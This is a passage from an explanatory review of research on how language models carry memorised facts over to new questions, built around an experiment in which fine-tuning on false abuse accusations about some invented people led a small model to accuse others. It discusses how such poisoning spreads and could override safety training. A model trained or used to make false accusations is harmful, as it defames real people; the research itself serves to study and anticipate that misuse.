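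The choice of model is another reason for caution. Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model without the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot. They tested two instruction-following models in the harmless experiments, but not in the harmful one. A model with safety training might reply that it has no evidence of any abuse, or refuse to discuss the accusation, though the second training could also override such replies. The experiment did not test this, because the base model had no safety training to override.

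Finally, the model memorised exactly one fact about Gene Finley and each of the other invented subjects, so it had only one name available to answer any question about them. A real mother whom a model has read about may have a husband, a sister, an employer and several children. For the accusation to spread to her, the model would have to pick one of those names over the others, or over replying that it does not know. A fairer test would have the model memorise several people connected to each subject, train it on accusations about only one kind of relation, and check which name it gives.

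## Why does a new relation spread to facts that were not retrained?

In the experiment on harmful uses by Wu and colleagues, the second round of training used only half of the memorised name pairs. It could not have taught the model who was paired with whom in the other half. The model's accusations about those people must therefore combine a pair it had already memorised with some change that affects all the pairs at once.

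At least three explanations could account for that change. The model may add separate contributions from the name and the question, so that a new question can elicit a name it had already learned. It may use one internal operation to answer several different questions. Or it may learn from examples that one fact goes with another, and extend the pattern to everyone the first fact applies to. All three could be true of the same model. The evidence for them comes from harmless relations, because Wu and colleagues did not test any explanation on their harmful model.

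### Adding up the name and the question

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, analyse a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has one layer, where commercial models have dozens. If it gives equal weight to the subject *s* and the relation *r*, the score of a possible answer *a* is a simple sum:

$$\text{score}(a \mid s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)$$

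*W* is a table of numbers learned during training, with a row for each answer and a column for each subject and each relation. The subject contributes the same amount whatever the question is.

To use invented numbers, suppose that memorisation has given "Cody Ross" 4 points in Gene Finley's column. At first, a question about abuse gives 5 points to "nobody" and none to any name. Training on accusations against other people then lowers "nobody" to 0 and raises names to 2.

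| Answer to "Gene Finley is abusing who?" | From the subject | From the question, before | Total before | From the question, after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cody Ross | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| "Nobody" | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model's top answer changes from "Nobody" to "Cody Ross" after the training, although the training never mentioned Gene Finley. What the model memorised about Finley has not changed, but the question no longer makes "Nobody" more likely than the memorised name.

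The extra 2 points for names are not necessary. In a real one-layer model, training on other people's accusations might raise the scores of only the names that appear in them. "Cody Ross" would then stay at 4 points, still more than "nobody" at 0 and the trained names at 2.

A model turns scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With 99 other candidate names, the probability of "Cody Ross" rises from 0.18 to only 0.36, because the other names share most of the rest. A model can therefore rank the memorised name first every time without giving it a high probability. This is one possible explanation for the gap between accuracy and object probability in Wu and colleagues' harmless runs.

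Additive recall predicts that a new relation will spread most easily when it takes the same type of answer as the old one. If someone asks whom Clara Bellmont is abusing, the university where she studied gets 4 points from the subject and none from the question. It therefore leads any person's name by only 2 points, whereas Cody Ross led by 4. If heavier training raised the score for people's names to 5, the model would accuse her of abusing an arbitrary person.

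The sum also does not distinguish between relatives. If a model had memorised the names of Gene Finley's mother and sister equally well, a question that favours all names equally would give both the same total.

Larger models appear to do something similar. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads attend mostly to the subject and extract its attributes. Others attend mostly to the relation and extract many answers that would suit it, and mixed heads do both. Their contributions add up at the end of the prompt. The subject heads respond to any prompt that calls for a fact, so they can extract attributes that are irrelevant to the question. For example, a subject head could supply a mother's name in answer to a question about abuse.

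The relative size of the two contributions also matters. According to *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), fine-tuning on facts that a model has stored poorly can lead it to ignore the subject's name and give a generic but plausible answer, even when the right fact is in its weights. In the sum, the question's contribution has grown too large for a weakly stored fact to outweigh. This would help to explain why Wu and colleagues found that longer memorisation led to much better answers later.

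Their results also suggest that a model can recall the object from the subject's name, even without a question. Given only the name, the model picked the right object from a hundred candidates 2% of the time before memorisation and 38% of the time afterwards. But the memorised statement also starts with the name, so this is weaker evidence for additive recall than the same score on an unrelated question would be.

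Two of their other results are hard to reconcile with a plain sum. One is that the multiple-choice score on new wordings rose substantially in the harmless runs. In the table above, "Cody Ross" ranks above every other name both before and after the second training, so under a plain sum, a test that offers only names should show no change.

The explanation could account for this if a question's wording initially makes the model favour particular names, and training on many different answers evens out that preference. The wrong options for one invented book include Jane Austen, Jules Verne and Julius Caesar, and "Who wrote" may well have made the model favour Austen at first. Training might also increase the weight that the model gives to the subject, a weight that Huang and colleagues hold fixed in this part of their analysis.

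The sum also doesn't explain why bare pairs fail, since they should put just as many points in the subject's column as pairs with the symbol do. The symbol must therefore contribute something that the sum leaves out.

### Connecting a question to a stored relation

Xu and Chen (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*. Their model also has one layer, but it adds an MLP, the block where many researchers believe transformers store most of their facts. The model first learns facts written as a subject, a phrase such as "was born in", and an answer. Because the phrase is always there, the model comes to depend on it and does poorly on questions that leave it out.

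Fine-tuning then presents some of the facts as questions, with a new marker in place of the phrase. Xu and Chen prove that, under suitable conditions, the marker comes to activate the same internal features as the phrases did. The model can then answer questions about facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

The fine-tuning does not have to cover every fact, but it does have to cover enough of the phrases through which the model learned them. Suppose there are *R* equivalent phrases, each fact came with *K* of them chosen at random, and fine-tuning uses *N* facts. The chance that it misses a particular phrase is

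$$\left(1 - \frac{K}{R}\right)^{N}$$

If each fact uses one of 20 phrases chosen at random, a set of ten facts leaves out about 60% of the phrases on average, while a set of 50 leaves out about 8%. Facts that the model learned only through an omitted phrase may remain in its weights but be inaccessible.

Wu and colleagues used one symbol for each relation, so *R* equals 1 and a single fact covers everything. This is a good explanation of why one question about one book was enough to unlock most of the others. Bare pairs have no shared phrase or symbol for the new question to connect to, so they should fail, and they did.

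In the harmful experiment, the model also memorised each relation through a single sentence, so by the same reasoning far fewer than 50 accusations might have been enough.

The proof assumes one relation and a highly simplified representation of words. Xu and Chen also found the trends they had predicted in experiments on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their new question asks for the same relation in a different way, whereas "is abusing" is a different relation. The proof does not depend on this difference, because the marker starts with no meaning. But a real question about abuse has a meaning from the start, and the model may already favour certain answers to it, such as "nobody".

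### Relations as linear maps

A related possibility is that models answer some questions with a reusable operation, and that the second training redirects a new question to an old operation. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues found that a surprisingly simple formula can approximate such operations:

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

Here *s* is the list of numbers that represents the subject partway through the network, and *o* is the list that the model converts into its answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the list $b_r$ depend only on the relation. Hernandez and colleagues estimated them from eight examples, then applied them to new subjects. They call this estimate faithful when it gives the same answer as the full model.

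For almost half of 47 relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for more than 60% of subjects. Running the formula backwards also showed how to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would give his instrument as the guitar. This suggests that the models use something like the formula to produce their answers, and that it is more than a summary of them.

If a model had one such map for mothers, the second training would only have to make questions about abuse use that map. The model would then answer those questions with the mothers it had memorised, for every person at once, without any change to the stored pairs.

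Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether each map is specific to one relation. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, first with the original 47 relations and then with an extended set of 79. They mainly used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

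Many maps worked well on relations other than their own. The dataset has separate relations for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic. The maps for these three relations were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the map estimated from characteristics. Several other swaps scored above 0.7. Swaps between relations with nothing in common scored zero.

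Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties. A map that seems to match capitals to their countries may in fact give the country of any subject, including a dish or a landmark. This would also explain why the maps can be compressed so much. As separate matrices, the 47 maps contain about 788 million numbers, but Christ and colleagues replaced them with a shared structure of less than a million that was at least as faithful.

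Some overlaps were accidental. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "biggest" starts with much the same letters as "big". The compressed maps generalised only partly to new subjects in the extended set, where their average faithfulness was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. They worked on entirely new relations only when these were so similar to familiar ones that the maps were practically interchangeable. Arithmetic was an exception, with a faithfulness of 0.96 on operations left out of training, such as "plus 6".

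A map that extracted "the person connected with X" would explain the spread of accusations. It would work for both mothers and victims, so the model would not need to link motherhood with abuse. But Christ and colleagues describe shared properties such as gender, country and antonyms, and linear maps work worst for relations between people. Hernandez and colleagues had already found a faithfulness below 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly.

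*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the map for a person's father. The map for a person's mother also had one of the lowest rates.

They argue that linear maps succeed when the subject alone makes the answer likely, whatever the question. To test this, they estimated what the model tends to produce after a neutral prompt, the subject followed by "is known for". This estimate used no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations it correlated at 0.74 with how faithful the maps were. When the model wrote freely about a subject, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's mother 10% of the time.

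The invented people might differ in this respect. Gene Finley is known only for having Cody Ross as a mother, so the name may evoke her more strongly than a celebrity's name evokes the celebrity's mother. But a linear map may still do badly, because the maps for real fathers and mothers did 38 and 30 percentage points worse than Rohweder and colleagues' estimate predicted. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers, almost all of which belong to only one person. The memorised pairs have the same property. Testing whether a linear map works for them would require fitting one to Wu and colleagues' model.

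Rohweder and colleagues also report an experiment that supports additive recall. The formula has one part that depends on the subject and another that is the same for every subject. They combined the subject-dependent part from one relation with the constant part from another, then counted the correct answers.

| Relation | Subjects | Both parts from this relation | Subject's part from a different relation | Fixed part alone |
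|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city of a country | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position an athlete plays | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The subject's part from one relation could replace the subject's part from another with little or moderate loss, both between capitals and largest cities and between positions and sports. So the subject seems to supply a set of associated facts, and the relation selects from it. If a mother's name is in the set, a question about abuse might select it in the same way. However, the swaps were between closely related questions, and the formula itself got only 12 of the 22 capitals right, while the full model got all 22.

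### Learning that one fact goes with another

Out-of-context reasoning is a third way a new relation can spread to facts that were not retrained. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in France and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in France. If asked what Raul codes in, it may answer Java. The model has extended the pattern from Alice to Raul, even though this was not in its training text and living in France does not cause people to use Java.

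Huang and colleagues tested such links in Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They divided made-up people into five groups and gave each group a fact, such as a country, and a consequence, such as a programming language. They trained the models on the fact for everyone but on the consequence for only 20% of each group, then asked the models for the consequence for the other 80%.

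One of the links is real and pairs cities with the languages people speak there. The others are fictitious and pair cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music. The score is the average rank of the intended answer among all possible answers, where 0 means the model always ranked it first.

| Model | City to true language | City to wrong language | Country to programming language | Profession to colour | Sport to music |
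|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Guessing provides a baseline for reading the table. Random guessing among the ten possible answers, five facts and five consequences, gives an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a colour, and guessed among the five colours, would have an average rank of 2.

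By that stricter standard, the models did better than guessing in 17 of the 20 tests with fictitious links. In ten of these tests the average rank was below 1, which is strong evidence that the link had spread. In others, such as professions and colours in OLMo-7B, the models had learned little beyond the type of answer. Qwen-2-7B did worse than guessing among the five languages when the link contradicted real geography, perhaps because it kept giving the true language.

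True links spread more reliably than false ones, but a link does not have to be true, or even make sense, to spread. Huang and colleagues note that as few as four examples per group could be enough.

### Why a few examples are enough

Huang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about their one-layer model. Its table *W* can take two forms. In the factorised form, which real transformers use, the model stores two matrices and multiplies them together:

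$$W = W_O W_V^{\top}$$

The combined form stores *W* directly. The combined and factorised versions can represent exactly the same tables, and in an experiment with 80 subjects both fitted the training data perfectly. Only the factorised version gave the right consequences for people whose consequences were not in the training data.

The two versions differ because, among the many tables that fit the data, training tends to reach a different one for each. It moves the combined version towards a table with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It moves the factorised version towards a table with a small nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of the separate patterns needed to build the table. The theorem describes the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

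These can lead to different answers. In a simplified example, Alice's column has a 1 for both France and Java. Raul's column has a 1 for France, but the training data don't determine his entry for Java.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | *x* |

The Frobenius norm is 1.73 if *x* is 0 and 2 if *x* is 1. The combined version therefore leaves the entry at 0, since any other value would increase the norm. The nuclear norm is 2.24 if *x* is 0 but only 2, its lowest possible value, if *x* is 1. A 1 makes Raul's column a copy of Alice's, so the table needs only one pattern, while a 0 would require a second. Training the factorised version therefore fills in the entry with a 1, even though the data contain no information about it, because copying Alice's column gives a smaller nuclear norm.

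The theorem puts a number on how strongly this happens. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Huang and colleagues scale it so that every trained case has a margin of at least 1. If each group has $m_{\text{train}}$ people whose consequence appears in training and $m_{\text{test}}$ people whose consequence does not, the margin for the untrained people is at least

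$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\ 1\right)$$

In a group of 20 people with a 20% split, 4 are trained and 16 are untrained, so the model's margin on untrained cases is guaranteed to be at least √(4/16) = 0.5 times its minimum margin on trained cases. With 1 trained and 99 untrained people, this factor is still about 0.1. In this idealised setting the scores keep growing as training continues, so any margin above zero eventually leads to a nearly certain answer. For the combined version, the margin between the possible consequences is exactly 0.

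The theorem does not apply to the accusations, though their 50 trained and 50 untrained pairs would give a guaranteed margin of 1 if it did. It requires answers that recur across subjects. What the model learns about Alice carries over to Raul because they both live in France and "Java" has already appeared as the right answer for her. In the mother and abuse test, each person presumably has a different mother, and none of the names in the untouched pairs has appeared as an answer to a question about abuse.

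Every group in the theorem then contains one person. For an untouched pair, $m_{\text{train}}$ and the guaranteed margin are both 0. The theorem does not rule out the accusation spreading, but it gives no reason to expect it.

Additive recall covers this gap because the old and new answers are the same. Gene Finley's name already raises the score for "Cody Ross", whereas Raul's doesn't raise the score for "Java" until the model infers the link. Out-of-context reasoning better fits harms involving people who share an attribute. If someone trained a model on false claims that a few members of a profession had committed a certain crime, the theorem suggests that the model might start making the same claim about other members. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues tested professions only with colours, but it needs fewer extra assumptions than applying their result to mothers.

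### Which stored facts support a new link

Huang and colleagues taught their models both the facts and the links. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) instead built links on facts that models already had from pretraining. For example, they replaced each continent with a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model to give "crab" for Paris, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it would give "crab" for Munich.

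They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. To avoid teaching false facts about the world, they presented the animals as emblems in a novel. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but how far the new relation spread varied greatly between original relations.

The best predictor of how far the new relation spread was how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original answers from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with how often the model gave the right animal for new subjects. The model's recall of the original facts had a weaker correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when Mehri and Schütze controlled for the classifier's accuracy. The classifier's accuracy remained a strong predictor after they controlled for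 recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how common the subjects were.

The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. If a model gave "zebra" for Munich, it had in effect placed Munich in Asia. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's mistakes among the subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on what a linear classifier can read from the subject's representation, even where the model would have stated the fact correctly.

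These are correlations, since Mehri and Schütze did not make a relation more or less readable to see whether the spread changed. They also required at least five subjects for every answer, which excludes a relation that links each person to a different mother. Their results therefore connect linear readability with out-of-context reasoning but provide little evidence about accusations against individual families. They also give another reason not to rely on recall tests, because a new relation can spread much more easily through one relation than through another that the model recalls equally well.

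### Machinery from earlier training

In the cases so far, the second training accounts for most of the spread. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that much of the mechanism may already exist from pretraining. After they fine-tuned a model on the statement that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it could answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese.

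"Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts" divides the parts of a model that let it draw conclusions from a new fact into three groups. Informative components store the fact, such as the link from John Doe to Tokyo. Upstream components process the prompt and bring "John Doe" to the place where the fact is stored. Downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Only the informative components have to change during fine-tuning, because the others can come from pretraining.

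To find the informative components, Feng and colleagues copied the fine-tuned weights of one component *C* into the original model and measured how much the answer improved:

$$I_C = \text{score with the new weights in } C - \text{score of the original model}$$

This measures the effect of changing part of the model, which a similarity between internal states does not. They used an approximation because it was faster to compute.

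Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires the upstream and downstream parts when it encounters consequences of facts it has already learned. If so, the order of training should matter, and it did in OLMo-7b and three other models of similar size, which failed to generalise if all the facts came after their consequences. Feng and colleagues also isolated what a model had learned about drawing a consequence, as a difference between weights. When they added this difference to another version of the model, that version drew false consequences of the same kind.

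Wu and colleagues' two stages come in the order this account requires. In the second stage, the model could have learned a general way to get from the question to the stored name, which would also work for the other pairs. The account also fits the finding that the model could straight away answer real questions about facts it memorised later with the same symbol, because it would already have learned how to get from the question to the name.

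If the harmful training created such a route, it should be transferable to another model. Nobody seems to have tried this, but one could calculate how the training on accusations changed the weights and add the same change to a model that had memorised different families. If that model began to accuse people whom neither set of accusations mentioned, the harmful part of the training would be separable from the facts it used.

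The layers that store a fact may also affect which questions the model can use it to answer. Feng and colleagues found that models learn facts in both early and late layers. Changes to early layers helped when the new fact was the first step in a chain, as with John Doe and Tokyo, while changes to late layers helped when it was the second step. In one example of the second case, a model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city with a certain temple. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* similarly reports two pathways for newly learned relations. A model can add the information while it processes the person's name, or retrieve it at the end of the prompt, just before answering. Sometimes either pathway is enough, and sometimes the model needs both.

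Bare pairs might also have failed because the second name always comes directly after the first, so the model never has to carry the information past any text in between. It has to do this when a symbol separates the names, and usually when it answers a question.

### Matching the explanations to the results

No single account covers everything that Wu and colleagues observed.

| Result | Best explanation | Remaining difficulty |
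|---|---|---|
| Accusations spread to untouched pairs | Additive recall, because the old and new answers are the same name | A plain sum does not explain better multiple-choice scores |
| The original answers survive | Additive recall, because the name keeps its points and the original question is separate | Training on a reworded harmless question did damage earlier answers |
| The model writes the memorised name more often after small talk | Additive recall, if the training increases the weight of the subject | This would make the spread less specific to the new relation |
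| Bare pairs fail, and one example can be enough with a symbol | A new question takes over a stored relation, as in Xu and Chen's theory | The harmful experiment used an ordinary sentence and at least 50 accusations |
| Facts memorised later can answer questions at once | A reusable route from question to fact, as Feng and colleagues describe | Wu and colleagues tested this only with harmless relations |

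The most plausible explanation for the accusations is additive recall combined with a question that takes over the stored relation. This explanation needs no link between motherhood and abuse, and it works even when every answer is a different name. Linear maps are a less plausible explanation because they handle relatives' names badly. Out-of-context reasoning is also less plausible because it depends on shared answers, which the accusations don't have.

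A small change to Wu and colleagues' experiment could test whether shared answers matter. The invented people could include groups of three siblings with the same mother, with only one sibling in each group accused in the second training. Additive recall predicts that the model would accuse the other two about as often as it accuses people without siblings. Out-of-context reasoning predicts that it would accuse them more often, because the theorem would guarantee a margin of √(1/2), or about 0.71, whereas it guarantees none in the original experiment.

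## When does a memorised fact fail to transfer?

After a little extra training, the model that Wu and colleagues used could answer new questions about pairs of names it had learned by rote. In most experiments, however, models that recite new facts almost perfectly often fail when a question changes the format of a fact, reverses it or combines it with another. These experiments all use harmless facts, but they help show which stored facts someone could redirect to harmful uses.

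### Storing a fact and extracting it

In a 2024 paper, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li distinguished between storing a fact and being able to extract it. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2024 paper, models trained first on statements and then on questions answered 9.7% of unseen questions, while models trained on both mixed together answered 88.6%.

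Zhang and colleagues ran their own version with Llama-3.2-3B and 10,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that always gave the same facts in the same order. The training questions covered half of the people, and the test questions covered the other half. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model got right.

| Training | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type | All |
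|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies first, then questions | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| Biographies and questions mixed | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 51.3 | 74.7 |

Both versions of the model could still complete at least 97% of the biographical statements, so forgetting does not explain the gap. The model trained in separate stages had learned to produce a person's employer after four earlier sentences, and a short question put it in a different internal state. Most of that difference disappeared when Zhang and colleagues cut the biography down to the one relevant sentence.

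This helps to explain why Wu and colleagues succeeded with separate training stages. Their statements contained only two names and a symbol, so the model did not have to learn a fact from within a longer text. In the biographies, the birth date is the first fact after the name, and it also transferred well when the stages were separate. A family tie that a model has read once, halfway through a long article, may be much harder to redirect than "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross".

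### Reversed questions

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model may learn that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross but be unable to name Cody Ross's child. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names alone is not always a fair test. In this example, the relation must also change from "mother" to "child", because Gene Finley is not Cody Ross's mother.

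Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem, such as training a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence instead of only predicting the next one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared such methods on four sets of reversed questions. The methods worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the name that originally came first. The model's internal states also suggested that it stores the two directions separately, so the methods seem to add a second entry for the reversed fact rather than create a single entry that works both ways.

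Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could reverse memorised facts about the "mother" relation. The model memorised 100 pairs, was trained on 50 of them in reverse, and then answered reversed questions about the other 50. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.26, so the method weakened the reversal curse but did not remove it. Longer memorisation improved accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.01, while a model with the original fact in its prompt answered every question correctly.

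Accusations should likewise be easier to elicit in the memorised direction, by asking about Gene Finley and not about Cody Ross.

### Two-step questions

Combining facts is even harder. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of a sample of questions about these facts.

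In one example, a model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is active in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The model is then asked which drug targets genes that are active in embryos. The question does not mention IGFBP3, so the model has to recall the gene and then use it to recall the drug.

After 50 passes through 1,000 facts, every model correctly answered at least 97% of the single-fact questions, but none correctly answered more than about 18% of the two-step ones. Dai and colleagues call this the Knowing-Using Gap. The table gives two-step accuracy with and without an intervention called self-patching.

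| Model | Biomedical | Biomedical, self-patched | Academic | Academic, self-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.078 | 0.440 | 0.046 | 0.286 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.114 | 0.542 | 0.052 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.504 | 0.068 | 0.310 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.102 | 0.316 | 0.082 | 0.182 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.240 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.182 | 0.458 | 0.072 | 0.222 |

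Transfer can also lag behind memorisation. Dai and colleagues trained models in separate runs, each on only the facts behind a single two-step question. Qwen-2.5-3B took about 11 passes to memorise the facts. By the thirtieth pass it answered 32% of the questions, and successful runs took about 17 passes on average. Training all the weights, instead of a small set of added ones, raised the final share of questions answered to 61%.

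### Moving a stored fact to another layer

Self-patching tests whether the missing information is already somewhere in the network. As a model reads a question, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. Dai and colleagues saved the numbers for "embryo" at one layer, ran the same question again, and replaced the numbers for "embryo" at another layer with the saved ones. The remaining layers then ran as usual. Because the saved numbers came from the same model and question, the intervention added no new facts.

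The patched scores are upper limits, because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and Qwen-2.5-3B's 36 layers make 1,296 pairs. As a control, Dai and colleagues copied in numbers from unrelated questions, which raised that model's accuracy only from 0.114 to 0.184. But they copied each layer's numbers only into the same layer, so each question had 36 chances to be recovered instead of 1,296.

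A better control used about 500 runs in which Qwen-2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to answer the two-step question. Copying the internal state for the name in the question recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen position. This suggests that the name's internal state contains information the model was failing to use.

Copying worked best from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers that the model's middle-layer reasoning does not use. Once the model can recite the facts, the training loss is almost zero, so further training hardly changes where they are stored. Copying a late state back to the middle may also help simply because the middle layers process the information again, which allows a second lookup.

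They turned this account into a training method by adding a term that pulls a middle layer's numbers for the name, $h_{\text{mid}}$, towards a later layer's numbers, $h_{\text{late}}$:

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{answer penalty} + \lambda \, \frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}} - h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, two-step accuracy rose from 0.096 to 0.187 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.085 to 0.166 in the 1.5B version. The gains in two LLaMA models were smaller, from 0.089 to 0.106 and from 0.132 to 0.157. Recall stayed at about 0.98 or higher. The method requires no two-step questions for training, but all four models still got more than 80% of two-step questions wrong.

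An earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt that storing facts in the wrong layers is the whole problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) forced Llama 3 8B to learn each pair's first fact in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, so that it could look them up in order. Its direct answers to two-step questions stayed close to chance. They also point out that if order were the only obstacle, random placement should put about half of the pairs in the right order and give about 50% accuracy.

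They suspect that the model recalls the intermediate name in a form it can't use for the next step. Training on single facts teaches a model to output "IGFBP3", but may not teach it to use that name internally to start another lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in a small model trained from scratch. When the second fact had appeared in training only on its own, the model always failed to use it as a second step. Its upper layers had learned to output a recalled name but could not start another lookup from it.

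Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem in that experiment, but it does not always work. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, an existing looped design answered almost no questions whose intermediate name was missing from the two-step training examples. A new design succeeded when it was trained only on answers. When it was trained on every token, as ordinary language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell.

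Training a model to combine facts about some people may not help it combine facts about others. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100,000 invented biographies. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding examples that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about that group to as much as 76%, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% for people whose facts had appeared only separately.

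### Combining a mother and a university

Wu and colleagues report more success with two-step questions, but on weaker evidence. Their model learned statements such as "A is the mother of B" and "B is educated at C", and then had to say where A's child was educated. Accuracy was 0.14 when the model had not memorised the mothers beforehand, stayed at 0.14 after 5, 10 and 15 passes of memorisation, and rose to 0.36 after 20. Multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and three quarters of that rise came in the first five passes. The late rise in one measure does not establish that memorisation steadily improves reasoning.

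Accuracy was 0.95 when both facts were in the prompt. But such a prompt needs to mention only one university, so the model could have copied its name without combining the two facts.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) uses a more demanding test, with several possible answers. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of those others. Models with up to 8 billion weights did not reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Since the prompt supplied the birth years, retrieving facts from the weights is only part of the difficulty.

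### What makes a question easy

Dai and colleagues also asked questions that combined two facts with the same answer. For example, a model learned separately that the protein ALB carries each of two drugs, and then had to name the protein that carries both. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.98, far above the scores for chains of facts. The model could answer correctly by recalling the protein it had memorised for either drug.

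The results make more sense if one asks whether the question contains the name under which the model stored the answer.

| Test | Source | Question contains that name? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised pair, new wording | Wu and colleagues | Yes | 0.75 |
| Protein that carries both drugs, and similar questions | Dai and colleagues | Yes | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Fact from a biography, separate training stages | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 0.16 to 0.79 |
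| Reversed pair | Wu and colleagues | No | 0.26 |
| Child's university | Wu and colleagues | No | 0.36 |
| Chain of two facts | Dai and colleagues | No | 0.05 to 0.18 |

A language model can usually return a stored answer to a new question easily, although the biographies show that this can fail if the model learned the fact inside a longer text. Computing a new answer from stored facts is much harder. The accusations are an easy case, because the question names Gene Finley and the false answer is the name the model already stored with that name.

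Models have difficulty drawing dangerous conclusions from facts scattered across documents. Suppose a model learns from one document where a woman works and from another where her employer has its only office. When asked directly which city she works in, the model will often fail to combine the two facts. The risk that it will name the city is greater if the office's location is common knowledge. When Balesni and colleagues taught a model one invented fact and relied on pretraining for the other, it answered about 20% of two-step questions correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were new.

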